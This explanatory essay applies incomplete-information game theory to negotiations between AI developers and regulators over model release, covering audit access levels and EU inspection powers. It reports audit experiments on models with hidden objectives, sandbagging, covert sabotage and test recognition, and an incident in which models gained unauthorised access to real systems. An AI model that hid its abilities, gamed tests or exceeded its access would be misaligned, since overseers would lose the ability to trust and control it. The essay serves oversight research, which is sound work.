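# How a regulator's access to an AI system changes negotiations over its deployment

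## The negotiation as a game of incomplete information

The developer, a company that has built an AI system and wants to release it, negotiates with the regulator, a public body that can allow, limit or prevent the release. The possible terms fall roughly into three kinds. Under full release, anyone may use the system. Under restricted release, use is limited to approved customers or approved purposes. Under no release, the system stays inside the company.

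Anthropic's newest AI models went through something like all three in June 2026. The US government first imposed restrictions that amounted to a ban of several weeks. *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (ABC News, 2026) linked the restrictions to concerns about cybersecurity. By 27 June the government had partly lifted the ban and was controlling which companies could use the models (Ruwitch and Simon, 2026, *Trump administration partially lifts export ban on Anthropic's most advanced AI model*). OpenAI, a rival, had agreed to let officials screen the users of its own new model. On 30 June, after a review, the Commerce Department cleared Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for wider access (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Officials' beliefs about the models had changed in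 those weeks, and perhaps the safeguards had too, but the models' commercial value and the damage they could do in the wrong hands had probably changed little.

If both sides knew for certain whether a system was safe or hazardous, they would have little to negotiate over. Otherwise, the regulator has to act on a belief about its safety. That belief depends on what the regulator can examine, which may be only the system's outputs or may include its internals and the developer's records. It also depends on what the developer knows, when it found out, and what it did in the meantime.

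### Harsanyi's lottery

The standard way of analysing such situations comes from John Harsanyi, an economist at Berkeley. In the 1960s he advised the US government on disarmament talks with the Soviet Union and found game theory an imperfect tool for them because neither side knew much about the other (Los Angeles Times, 2000).

A regulator has to guess how dangerous the developer thinks its system is. The developer has to guess what the regulator's guess is, the regulator has to guess at that, and so on without end. Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, blamed this regress for slow progress in the theory of such games and proposed a way around it. In his model, a lottery takes place before anyone moves and settles every fact that some player is unsure of. All the players know the odds of the lottery, but each sees only part of the result.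 A single probability distribution then replaces the endless series of guesses about guesses.

Harsanyi called the private part of the result a player's "type". In his model, each player knows his own type but generally does not know the others'. For a release decision, it is more convenient to assign the type to the AI system, which is either safe or hazardous. The developer may or may not know which.

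The lottery also helps distinguish two terms that are easy to confuse. Harsanyi used *incomplete information* for ignorance of the rules of the game, including the payoffs, and *imperfect information* for ignorance of some earlier move in a game whose rules everyone knows. The lottery turns incomplete information into imperfect information. A regulator who does not know the payoffs from a release is now treated as knowing the odds of each possibility but not which one was drawn. Economists still called the new game one of incomplete information, as the economist Eric Rasmusen (2009) points out in lecture slides, so both terms now often describe the same situation.

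If no player knows some fact, Harsanyi removes it from the game by averaging over its possible values, so shared ignorance gives no player private information. His construction also covers a player who does not know whether another player knows something. For example, a regulator may be unable to tell whether a developer has already run a certain test. The lottery can then include a draw for whether the developer ran it.

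The model assumes that both players start from the same odds, so any later disagreement must come from different evidence. Rasmusen calls this the Harsanyi doctrine and gives the example of a war in which Germany puts its chance of victory at 0.8 while France puts Germany's chance at 0.4. A modeller may not simply assume this difference. Both countries must start from a common figure and diverge because Germany has learned something, such as that its general is a genius. For AI this is a strong assumption, since informed people who have read the same evaluations still disagree widely about the danger. A regulator that starts out more pessimistic than the developer can still act on its own belief, but each side would then have trouble telling whether the other's firmness came from private evidence or from temperament. Harsanyi later extended the theory to cover such inconsistent beliefs, which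 makes it somewhat more complicated.

### The release game

A small numerical example, the release game, makes it possible to see what information is worth to each side. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Static Games of Incomplete Information* lists the parts that such a game needs: players, actions, types, payoffs and beliefs. The players here are one developer and one regulator. The type is safe or hazardous, and both players know that the system is safe with probability 0.7. The regulator chooses the terms, and the payoffs are these:

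| Terms | Developer | Regulator, if the system is safe | Regulator, if it is hazardous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | 10 | +4 | −16 |
| Restricted release | 5 | +2 | −2 |
| No release | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The numbers are illustrative, not estimates from a real system. With these numbers, restriction halves the benefit of a safe system but removes seven-eighths of the harm from a hazardous one, which is the usual reason for having a middle option. The developer earns the same from a hazardous system as from a safe one. This assumption is harsh on developers, who may face lawsuits or lose customers after an accident, but it isolates the conflict of interest that makes oversight necessary.

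Let *p* be the regulator's belief that the system is safe. Its expected payoffs are

$$\text{full: } 4p - 16(1-p) = 20p - 16$$

$$\text{restricted: } 2p - 2(1-p) = 4p - 2$$

$$\text{none: } 0$$

Restricted release beats no release when 4*p* − 2 is above zero, which means *p* is above 0.5. Full release matches restricted release when 20*p* − 16 equals 4*p* − 2, at *p* = 0.875. So the regulator blocks the system when its belief is below 0.5, restricts it from 0.5 up to 0.875, and allows full release at 0.875 or above. Without the restricted option, the regulator would allow full release at 0.8 or above and block the system below that. At the starting belief of 0.7, the developer can therefore release the system only because restriction is an option.

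In the first benchmark, neither side learns anything. At *p* = 0.7, full release is worth −2 to the regulator and restricted release is worth 0.80, so the regulator restricts release and the developer gets 5. In the second benchmark, both sides learn the system's type for certain. The regulator allows full release if the system is safe, which happens seven times in ten, and blocks it otherwise. On average, the developer gets 7 and the regulator gets 2.80.

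Perfect information therefore raises each side's average payoff by 2, so a developer that did not yet know its system's type would agree in advance to a perfect examination. A developer that already knew its system was hazardous would refuse, because the examination would reduce its payoff from 5 to 0. Most of the difficulty in the negotiation comes from this difference between a developer's average payoff and its payoff once it knows its system's type.

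The zeros in the bottom row may be wrong, because a company can keep using a system that it never releases. Kwon and Casper (2026) argue in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that such use is often valuable, has fewer safeguards, and gives outsiders none of the signals that a public product does. They cite a statement by Anthropic's chief executive that AI wrote about 90% of the company's internal code. They also cite the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in September 2025, which would be enforced only for systems released outside the company. If internal use carries the same risk whatever the regulator decides, it lowers all three of the regulator's payoffs equally and the thresholds don't change. If a blocked developer would use the system more internally, blocking is less attractive than the table suggests.

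### From a test result to a belief

The starting figure of 0.7 is the *prior*. A *signal* is an observation whose probability depends on the type, for example a pass on a safety test that hazardous systems pass less often than safe ones. The *posterior* is the belief after the signal, and Bayes' rule gives it: the probability of being safe and passing, divided by the probability of passing at all. Take a test that every safe system passes and that one hazardous system in three also passes. After a pass,

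$$P(\text{safe} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{0.7 \times 1}{0.7 \times 1 + 0.3 \times \tfrac{1}{3}} = 0.875$$

which is just enough for full release. A slightly leakier test would leave a passing system where it started, under restricted release. Even so, that test would still be useful to the regulator, because a failure would prove the system hazardous and the regulator would block it. The developer would only lose by it. Since the regulator's choice changes only at 0.5 and 0.875, evidence that moves the belief without crossing either line has no effect on the terms.

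In theory, a long run of clean test results can change beliefs a great deal. Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, start from a 50% chance that an AI coding assistant is misaligned, meaning that it has undesirable objectives. They suppose that a misaligned assistant would write insecure code on 1% of tasks, independently each time. After 1,000 tests with no insecure code, the odds that the assistant is misaligned fall below 1 in 20,000. Kovařík and colleagues call this argument naïve and present it in order to attack it, because it assumes that the 1% rate stays the same whether or not the assistant is being tested. A decent defence of toy models, including this one, is that writing an assumption down as a number lets other people see it and object to it.

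### Equilibrium, pooling and separating

The regulator can get evidence from tests and from the developer's conduct: whether it applies for full release, what it offers to show, and what it declares. Conduct is harder to interpret because the meaning of an action depends on which kinds of developer would take it, and that depends on how the regulator will interpret it.

Harsanyi's *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, Part II* (1968) showed that the Nash equilibria of the game with the lottery (combinations of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone) yield equilibria of the original game. For games with moves in sequence, economists generally use a stricter notion, *perfect Bayesian equilibrium*, which Rasmusen's textbook chapter *Dynamic Games with Incomplete Information* (2005) defines as a set of strategies together with beliefs. At every point,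 each player's strategy must be a best reply given the beliefs and the other players' strategies, and the beliefs must follow from the strategies by Bayes' rule wherever it applies. To find such an equilibrium, one guesses a set of strategies, works out the beliefs they would produce, and checks whether any player would want to deviate.

Suppose that a developer who knows its system's type can declare the system safe or hazardous at no cost. In a *separating* equilibrium the types act differently, so only developers with safe systems would declare them safe, and the regulator would believe them and allow full release. But a developer with a hazardous system could then get 10 instead of 0 by making the same declaration, so this cannot be an equilibrium. In a *pooling* equilibrium both types act alike. Every developer declares its system safe, the regulator's belief stays at 0.7, and the system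 gets restricted release, just as it would without a declaration. Slantchev (2014) adds a third kind of strategy, *semi-separating*. For instance, a developer with a hazardous system might declare it safe only some of the time, so that the declaration carries some information but doesn't fully reveal the type.

The types do separate when the wrong type would lose by imitating the right one. Rasmusen's example is admission to a PhD programme in economics. One applicant in ten loves economics and nine in ten hate it. Admitting a lover gives both sides a payoff of +20, and admitting a hater gives both sides -10. A rejected applicant loses 1 for the trouble of applying. In one equilibrium, only the lovers apply and the university admits them all. The haters have no reason to imitate them, because admission would leave a hater worse off than not applying. In the release game, full release gives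 either type a payoff of 10, so the wrong type has no such reason to hold back. Separating the types there requires something from outside the game: a test, a penalty, or a document that is hard to forge.

The admissions game has a second equilibrium, in which nobody applies. The university would reject any applicant because it believes that nine in ten such people hate the subject, so even those who love it don't apply. Bayes' rule can't determine what the university should believe if someone does apply, because applications have zero probability in this equilibrium and the formula would divide by zero. The modeller has to supply that belief. If the university keeps its prior, the equilibrium survives. If it reasons that only someone who loves the subject could gain from applying, it admits the applicant and the equilibrium breaks down. A regulator would face the same problem if no developer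 ever volunteered its internal records and then one did. The disclosure could suggest that the developer is confident or that it has carefully removed damaging records, and the terms on offer could depend entirely on which explanation the regulator believes.

### Three information structures

An *information structure* specifies which signals each player sees and what each player knows about the other's signals. Three information structures matter most for a release decision, and the payoffs in the table are the same in all three.

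Under *symmetric imperfect information*, neither side knows the type and both see the same signals, so both are uncertain but neither has private information. An example is a developer and a regulator who jointly commission an outside laboratory and receive the same report at the same time. In the corresponding variant of poker in Rasmusen's slides, the dealer deals all the cards face down and nobody may look even at their own before betting.

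Under *one-sided observation*, both sides start equally uncertain, and then only one sees a result. A developer might run a final internal test after submitting the system and be the only one to see the score. Or a government laboratory might test the system with classified methods and keep the findings to itself. The second case resembles Indian poker, in which each player holds a card against their forehead so that everyone else can see it but they can't.

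The third structure is *asymmetric information*, used here in the narrow sense that the developer knows the type from the start and can act on that knowledge before the regulator sees anything. The Volkswagen emissions scandal, which Kovařík and colleagues use as an example, fits this description. The cars' software could detect an emissions test and switch temporarily to a low-emission mode. An AI developer could similarly discover a dangerous ability, train the system to hide it on the questions the regulator is known to ask, and then submit the system for testing. This is *gaming* the test, which makes a hazardous system more likely to pass without making it any safer.

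Textbooks draw the line between the last two differently. Rasmusen calls a game symmetric only if no player has information different from any other's when choosing, so one-sided observation already makes information asymmetric. Harsanyi's lottery shows this formally. If the lottery draws the test result as well as the type, and only one player sees the result, then the result is that player's private information like any other.

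They are kept apart because it matters whether the developer can act on its knowledge before the test. In the earlier example, a third of hazardous systems pass the test. If the developer learns nothing until the test is over, that rate depends only on the test, and a regulator who sees a pass can raise its probability that the system is safe to 0.875 without considering the developer's behaviour. If the developer knew beforehand and could prepare, the rate might have risen to nine in ten. A pass would then raise the probability only to 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.27), or about 0.72, and the system would stay under restricted release. To interpret the pass, the regulator would have to judge what a developer with a hazardous system would have done, which Bayes' rule cannot provide by itself. Rasmusen makes the same point about an ordinary signalling game, where the beliefs cannot be calculated independently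 of the equilibrium.

One-sided observation can still do harm. If only the developer has seen a bad result, it can keep quiet, and what the regulator should conclude from the silence again depends on strategy. But the developer cannot change the result. Real developers are also somewhere between the cases, since they may have suspicions from training but are far from knowing the type.

Most published models of AI regulation assume one fixed arrangement. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) models a provider with private information and a regulator who can only observe the system's behaviour. It distinguishes the possibility that the provider may be hiding something from the noise in any finite sample of behaviour, which is present even if the provider hides nothing. *Governing AI Forgetting* (2026) models audits that check whether a company has removed someone's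 data from a trained system. Here, by contrast, the auditor knows the relevant characteristics of the model, and only each side's action is hidden. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) treats the regulator's requirements as fixed numbers and gives the strategic choices to two firms, one of which builds on the other's investment.

No published model appears to solve all three information structures together, and results from models with different players and payoffs can't be compared directly. Analyzing the release game under each structure in turn changes only who knows what, so any difference in the outcome comes from information alone. The comparison still combines results from separate literatures and relies on invented numbers. Only the direction of an effect, not its size, can carry over to real negotiations, and only where the theorems and experiments agree.

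## What the regulator can see, and how much it reveals

The regulator in the release game gets its evidence from one test, which every safe system and a third of hazardous systems pass. In practice, pass rates depend partly on what the regulator is allowed to examine, which can be anything from a chat window to the developer's own test records.

### Kinds of access

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, adapted a classification from software testing. Behavioural access, which they call *black-box*, lets an examiner send the system chosen inputs and study the outputs. *Grey-box* access adds a limited view of the inside, such as the probability the system gives to each possible next word. *White-box* access is full access to the system. The examiner can read its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and its activations (the intermediate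 values it computes while handling an input), calculate gradients, which show how a small change would alter the output, and fine-tune the system (train it further). They also added a category of their own, *outside-the-box* access, for information about how the developer built and uses the system: source code, training data, documentation and the results of internal tests.

White-box and outside-the-box access both count as internal access, but a developer can grant either without the other. For example, it could give the regulator the model's weights but no documents, or the reverse.

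With behavioural access, an examiner can run standard tests and search for inputs that produce harmful outputs, but there are far too many possible inputs to try them all. If a query produces working instructions for a weapon, the examiner knows that the system can give them. A thousand refusals don't prove that it can't, because the results for the inputs tried guarantee nothing about the others without further assumptions. The test in the release game can likewise confirm a danger but can't rule one out.

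With white-box access, an examiner can use gradients to find which change to an input would push the system furthest towards a forbidden output, which is usually faster than trial and error. Safety training often suppresses dangerous knowledge without removing it, and a few new training examples can bring it back, so an examiner who is allowed to fine-tune the system can check what is still there. Activations can sometimes provide evidence that a fault is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might tailor its answers to a user's politics. With queries alone, an examiner can only collect conversations in which it doesn't do this. There is stronger evidence that the fault is absent if no classifier can tell from the activations whether the user is conservative or liberal.

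Outside-the-box access helps the examiner decide where to look. Records of the developer's own tests show which areas the developer has neglected, and training data can reveal the source of a fault. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) lists the kinds of company information an auditor might want, including organisation charts, safety policies, internal reports, incident records, staff interviews, logs and code.

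Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that every auditor should have at least behavioural access. Testing a system's behaviour gives direct evidence about the system itself, whereas documents and training data are less conclusive evidence of what it will do. The same test also works on systems built in different ways, costs less, and doesn't require the developer to reveal trade secrets. They accept that behavioural audits miss some things, including the developer's intentions and whether it followed good practice. But they doubt that auditors often need access to everything that went into a system, since nobody can tailor a large-scale auditing procedure to each system.

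To decide how much more access an auditor needs, Cen and Alur treat the audit as a hypothesis test. The starting hypothesis works like a legal presumption, for instance that the system complies with the law, and whoever wants to overturn it bears the burden of proof. The auditor sets acceptable error rates and then works out what evidence would achieve them. This method is useful, but the auditor still needs a basis for choosing the error rates. In the release game, the payoffs determine the error rates, and there are three possible decisions instead of two.

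Even developers with no hazard to hide may resist internal access, because weights can leak and a thief could then use the system without any safeguards. To reduce this risk, Casper and colleagues suggest that auditors run white-box methods through an interface that doesn't let them copy the weights, or work at the developer's offices, much as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors visit nuclear sites. Still, a regulator who is refused access can't easily tell whether the developer is worried about leaks or hiding a hazard.

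### Assurance levels

More access allows stronger conclusions but costs more. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make this trade-off explicit. Each level includes the access granted at the levels below it, and the costs are rough estimates.

| Level | Access to the system | Access to the company | What auditors could still miss | Cost |
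|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Queries to several versions, with safety filters on or off | Written statements, some documents, key staff | Any intentional concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Grey-box access, samples of training and test logs | Safety documentation, decision records, some training data, wider interviews | Long-running concealment, undisclosed training runs | About $1 million or more |
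| AAL-3, high | White-box access to all models, all training data, continuous monitoring | Any system, process or decision | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Tamper-evident logs and checks on the hardware itself | Several independent teams, unannounced inspections | Entirely new evasion techniques | Several million dollars a year |

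Papers define these labels slightly differently. Brundage and colleagues include the model's output probabilities in black-box access at AAL-1, while Casper and colleagues classify them as grey-box.

The levels differ most in what the auditor assumes about the company. At AAL-1, auditors largely accept its statements without checking them. At AAL-2, they check a sample but assume that the rest is similar and that nobody is actively deceiving them. An AAL-4 audit should be reliable even if the company takes every opportunity to cheat. The lower levels therefore mostly help a regulator catch honest mistakes, and are much less useful against a developer that knows its system is hazardous and has prepared for the audit.

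In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged that only AAL-1 was achievable immediately, so a regulator could not yet get protection against deliberate deception. They expected AAL-2 to become possible by the middle of the year, and thought AAL-3 and AAL-4 might follow during 2027 if serious investment began soon.

### What EU law lets the Commission demand

The European Union's AI Act gives the European Commission a broad right of access to general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, starting with documents. Under Article 91, the Commission may ask a provider for the documentation the Act requires and for anything else it needs to assess compliance (SpringLex, *Article 91 Power to request documentation and information*, 2024).

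The next step is access to the model itself. According to the European Commission's *Article 92* (text as of 27 July 2026), the Commission's AI Office may evaluate a model when the documents are not enough to assess compliance, or to investigate systemic risks across the Union, for example after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The Commission may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation, and may request access through a programming interface or other technical means, "including source code".

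Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), those other means can include access to the weights, the infrastructure that runs the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state during an interaction. The Commission may ask for every level of access that the provider's own employees have. The access must suit the purpose of the evaluation, and the provider must not impose technical limits that would seriously impede the evaluation. In an urgent case, the Commission may keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if it makes an initial finding that the provider has broken the Act.

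Two of the procedural rules mean that the Commission may, for a while, know a result that the provider doesn't. The Commission may require the provider to switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators do. The provider has no right to see the file until the Commission notifies it of preliminary findings, after which it has at least 21 days to respond.

These powers took effect on 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The first known uses have been demands for information. The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*), and they covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright (Euractiv, *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). In November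 the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The AI Office has also asked outside experts for advice on evaluating models with systemic risk (European Commission, *Call for participants*).

The Commission's capacity to use this access is more limited. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff just before the powers took effect, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

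### From access to a signal

How a regulator uses its access depends on how much the resulting evidence changes its beliefs. The standard tool for comparing pieces of evidence is an ordering that the statistician David Blackwell developed in the early 1950s. Under this ordering, one signal is at least as informative as another if adding noise to the first can produce the second.

Suppose that a thorough internal examination passes every safe system and one hazardous system in six. Now let a careless clerk handle the results and change one failure in five to a pass, at random. The pass rate for hazardous systems rises to 1/6 + (5/6 × 1/5), which is 1/3, the same as for the behavioural test. In matrix form, with rows for safe and hazardous systems and columns for pass and fail:

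$$\begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\\ \tfrac16 & \tfrac56\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\\ \tfrac15 & \tfrac45\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\\ \tfrac13 & \tfrac23\end{pmatrix}$$

The behavioural test is therefore a noisy version of the internal examination, and the internal examination ranks higher.

Blackwell proved that this ranking holds exactly when every decision-maker, whatever their payoffs and starting belief, does at least as well with the higher-ranked signal. One direction is easy to prove, because anyone with the better signal can do at least as well by adding the noise themselves and acting as they would have on the worse one. It is harder to prove the converse, that a signal everyone prefers can be turned into the other by adding noise.

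Many pairs of signals have no ranking. Imagine an internal probe that catches nine hazardous systems in ten but also raises a false alarm on three safe systems in ten. No amount of added noise would turn the probe into the behavioural test, which never fails a safe system, or the behavioural test into the probe. The better choice then depends on the payoffs. These are the regulator's average payoffs in the release game, where it acts on each result in the best available way:

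| Evidence | Safe systems that pass | Hazardous systems that pass | Regulator's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.80 |
| Behavioural test | All | 1 in 3 | 1.20 |
| Internal probe | 7 in 10 | 1 in 10 | 1.48 |
| Internal examination | All | 1 in 6 | 2.00 |
| Behavioural test and probe together | – | – | 2.04 |
| Perfect information | All | None | 2.80 |

The probe does better than the behavioural test here because missing a hazardous system does so much harm. If hazardous systems did half as much harm, the behavioural test would do better, at 2.00 against 1.87 for the probe. The combined figure is based on the assumption that the two methods make mistakes independently.

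A regulator who already has the behavioural test can't lose by adding the probe as long as the developer's behaviour stays the same, since the regulator can always ignore the new result. If the developer changes its behaviour in response to the access, the regulator can end up worse off.

The types of access partly follow this ordering. In Casper and colleagues' list of auditing techniques, white-box access permits every technique that queries permit, and more. Outside-the-box access without queries can't be ranked against either, because it gives an examiner documents that queries don't reveal but no way to test anything.

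But Blackwell's result is about signals, and access is only an opportunity to obtain one. The signal also depends on the examiner's methods, skill and time. An examiner who can't interpret activations gains nothing from seeing them, and one who spends a week trying may have less time for methods that work. Researchers have begun to test how much this matters by planting a fault in a model and asking examiners to find it.

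### Four experiments with a known answer

In Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), researchers gave a model a hidden objective, which was to get high scores from the automated system that rates answers during training by exploiting 52 invented errors in its scoring. For instance, the model put chocolate into recipes where it didn't belong. Four teams who knew nothing about the objective investigated the model. They had to explain one odd behaviour and list any others with the same cause. Three teams succeeded, and the one that failed was the only one without access to the training data.

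The teams' success seems to have come mostly from outside-the-box access, in this case to the training documents. Every successful team made its breakthrough by finding the small set of documents that described the judge's errors. The best team used an interpretability tool, a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations into features that people can often understand. With it, one researcher found the relevant training data in 90 minutes. However, Anthropic later found that an ordinary search of the documents by meaning, using the same prompt, worked equally well.

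Interpretability did have an advantage in a harder version of the task. When the researchers started from an odd recipe, searching the documents turned up only more recipes, but the autoencoder led them to features about the judge's errors. They could also switch those features on and off to confirm that the features caused the behaviour. Anthropic warns against reading much into a comparison of four teams, and a real model's training data may not clearly explain its faults.

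Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger comparison in *AuditBench*. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, quietly favouring Russia's interests, or opposing AI regulation. An AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, investigated each target 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the hidden behaviour in each run, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right.

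The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with only ordinary chat (about 37% in an earlier version of the results). The three best tools raised the figure to 58.0%, 53.2% and 51.6%. All three were behavioural, and each used a second AI model to write many varied prompts. They also sampled the target in unusual ways, for example by having it continue raw text or write the user's side of a conversation. A regulator with only a public chat window could not do most of this, so the details of behavioural access matter too.

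The white-box tools gave mixed results. On the group of models easiest to audit, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On the models most resistant to questioning, the agent did slightly worse with them than with chat alone. One tool altered the target's activations to make it more honest, which cut the overall success rate to 22.3% because the altered models often reported faults they didn't have.

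According to Blackwell, extra information should never make a perfect reasoner do worse, because a perfect reasoner would discount the false confessions. The agents here were imperfect. Sheshadri and colleagues found that they often tried a useful tool only five to ten times before going back to conversation. They also followed false leads, or saw the right evidence and drew the wrong conclusion. When one target had a habit of cheating on programming tests, the autoencoder produced features about the format of programming problems, but the agents kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. A more capable agent might well do better, so the percentages will probably become outdated sooner than the general point.

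In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues tested whether people could identify models that *sandbag*, meaning that they hide abilities during a test. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, helped to run the experiment. A team of three or four people received the weights of five models, two of which sandbagged. In the first phase, the team could read activations but not train the models. After up to 160 person-hours, they had classified one model correctly. They suspected all three benign models and wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", which was one of the sandbaggers.

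The team had better evidence than it used. Probes for signs of deception in a model's activations had correctly pointed to one model that was sandbagging. But the probes also fired on harmless quirks, so the examiners didn't trust them enough to use them.

In the second phase, the team could also train the models, with up to 80 more person-hours. Training on a single worked example was enough to bring out a sandbagger's full ability, and it exposed Cedar. The team also cleared a benign model it had wrongly suspected, but it lost confidence in its one earlier correct answer and finished with two correct answers out of five. Later analysis suggested that the team would probably have caught the second sandbagger with enough time to train that model on the right task. But training sometimes improves benign models too, so a jump in performance is ambiguous.

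The test was hard because the opposing team built its models to defeat the examiners, who under the rules got no information about how the models had been trained. The experiment covered only one team and ten models across a practice game and the final, so Taylor and colleagues do not claim to have measured a detection rate. But it shows that skilled people can have a model's weights and still be badly wrong.

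An easier target produced a very different result. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues tested a light version of the audit that Anthropic runs before it releases a model (*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, 2026). Three of the five models would sabotage Anthropic's work, for instance by deleting data, and made no special effort to hide it. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations per audit, and a researcher then had two hours to review the evidence. He classified all five models correctly, putting the probability that a model was a saboteur above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each benign model.

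The agent's summaries and average scores identified only one of the three saboteurs. It had usually flagged the incriminating conversations individually, but they were hard to notice among thousands of others once it combined the results. The researcher found them by reading the highest-scoring conversations. The evidence came almost entirely from the models' outputs and written reasoning, so little more than behavioural access was needed here. Treutlein and colleagues expect that subtler sabotage, or a model that recognises when it is being audited, would be much harder to catch.

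### A right of access is not an accuracy rate

The experiments don't show that each further level of access gives a better answer. Training data mattered most in one, clever prompting in another, and the ability to retrain the model in a third. The examiners with the weights did worst, mainly because they had the most evasive models. All four experiments tested for hidden tendencies or abilities in a model, but a regulator would often have to judge other things, such as whether the safeguards around a model will hold.

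In the release game, an examination's value depends on how often safe and hazardous systems pass. In the final results of the sandbagging experiment, the examiners cleared one of the three benign models and one of the two sandbaggers. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that these rates were typical. A regulator who trusted them and started with a 0.7 probability that the system was safe would move to about 0.61 after a clearance and 0.76 after a warning. Both beliefs lie between 0.5 and 0.875, so the regulator would choose restricted release whatever the examiners reported, and its average payoff would stay at 0.80, the same as without an examination. If the examiners matched the saboteur audit's perfect score, its average payoff would be 2.80.

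The EU's right to demand weights is the same in both cases. A model of negotiation must therefore include the accuracy of the signal, and each side's beliefs about it, as separate inputs. A developer with a hazardous system has little reason to fear handing over its weights if it thinks the regulator can't interpret them.

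## When developer and regulator are equally uncertain

A regulator that receives a model's weights may be unable to interpret them, and the developer may be unable to interpret them either. Companies train AI models instead of programming their behaviour line by line, so a company can have all of a model's weights without knowing what the model will do in a situation nobody has tested.

This leaves two gaps in knowledge. The *system-developer gap* is what the developer doesn't know about its system. The *developer-regulator gap* is what the developer knows and the regulator doesn't. If the developer opens its documents, test records and staff to the regulator, the developer-regulator gap can close completely. The system-developer gap doesn't narrow unless the regulator's staff notice something the developer's staff missed. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) similarly distinguishes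 corporate secrecy, which disclosure can in principle remove, from the growing distance between what AI systems can do and what their overseers can assess, which disclosure alone can't remove.

Developers' own reports suggest that the system-developer gap is wide. In its April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic wrote that it did not believe the model had dangerous coherent goals, but that it had seen the model show some willingness to perform misaligned actions. Most of the company's tests of autonomous work had become too easy for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, so Anthropic based its conclusion about that model's abilities mainly on a survey of 16 employees, according to the independent evaluator METR (*Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*). Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring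 the risk of losing control of AI. It's hard to tell whether training has made a model safer or has only taught it to do well on the tests.

Some models also recognise tests. According to the newsletter Transformer, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra does so often enough that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator with early access, concluded that its tests had become less useful. On the hazardous tasks in *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark for models that control robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which its reasoning suggested that it suspected a test, and in 39% of the others. The effect isn't systematic, and one model reasoned that it was probably in a simulation but went ahead anyway. When suspicion of a test improves a model's behaviour, though, the results mislead the developer as much as the regulator.

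A company's files can contain facts that nobody at the company knows yet. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that some of its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests, because a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. The company reviewed more than 141,000 transcripts (Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026)).

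### A public test

Suppose, then, that developer and regulator both put the probability that the system is safe at 0.7, and that both will see the result of one test. Safe systems pass it with probability 0.9 and hazardous ones with probability 0.2. The overall chance of a pass is

$$0.7 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.2 = 0.63 + 0.06 = 0.69$$

and Bayes' rule gives the two possible beliefs:

$$P(\text{safe} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{0.63}{0.69} \approx 0.913 \qquad P(\text{safe} \mid \text{fail}) = \frac{0.07}{0.31} \approx 0.226$$

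The regulator allows full release after a pass, which takes the belief above 0.875, and blocks the system after a failure, which takes it below 0.5. The developer gets 10 with probability 0.69, or 6.90 on average. The regulator gets 0.63 × 4 − 0.06 × 16 = 1.56 on average.

The developer and the regulator both do better with the test than without it, when restricted release gave them 5 and 0.80. The developer would agree to the test voluntarily and would pay up to 1.90 for it. The regulator still gets 1.24 less than it would with perfect information. Hazardous systems that pass the test account for 0.96 of this loss, and safe systems that fail it account for 0.28.

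Since the developer has no private knowledge to reveal, the regulator can work out its belief from the test alone.

### When the developer designs the test

So far the test has been fixed. In *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011), the economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow asked what happens if the side that wants a favourable decision can choose the test. In their example, a prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge starts with a 0.3 probability of guilt and convicts if it reaches 0.5. The prosecutor decides which witnesses to question and which forensic tests to order, but must report the full outcome.

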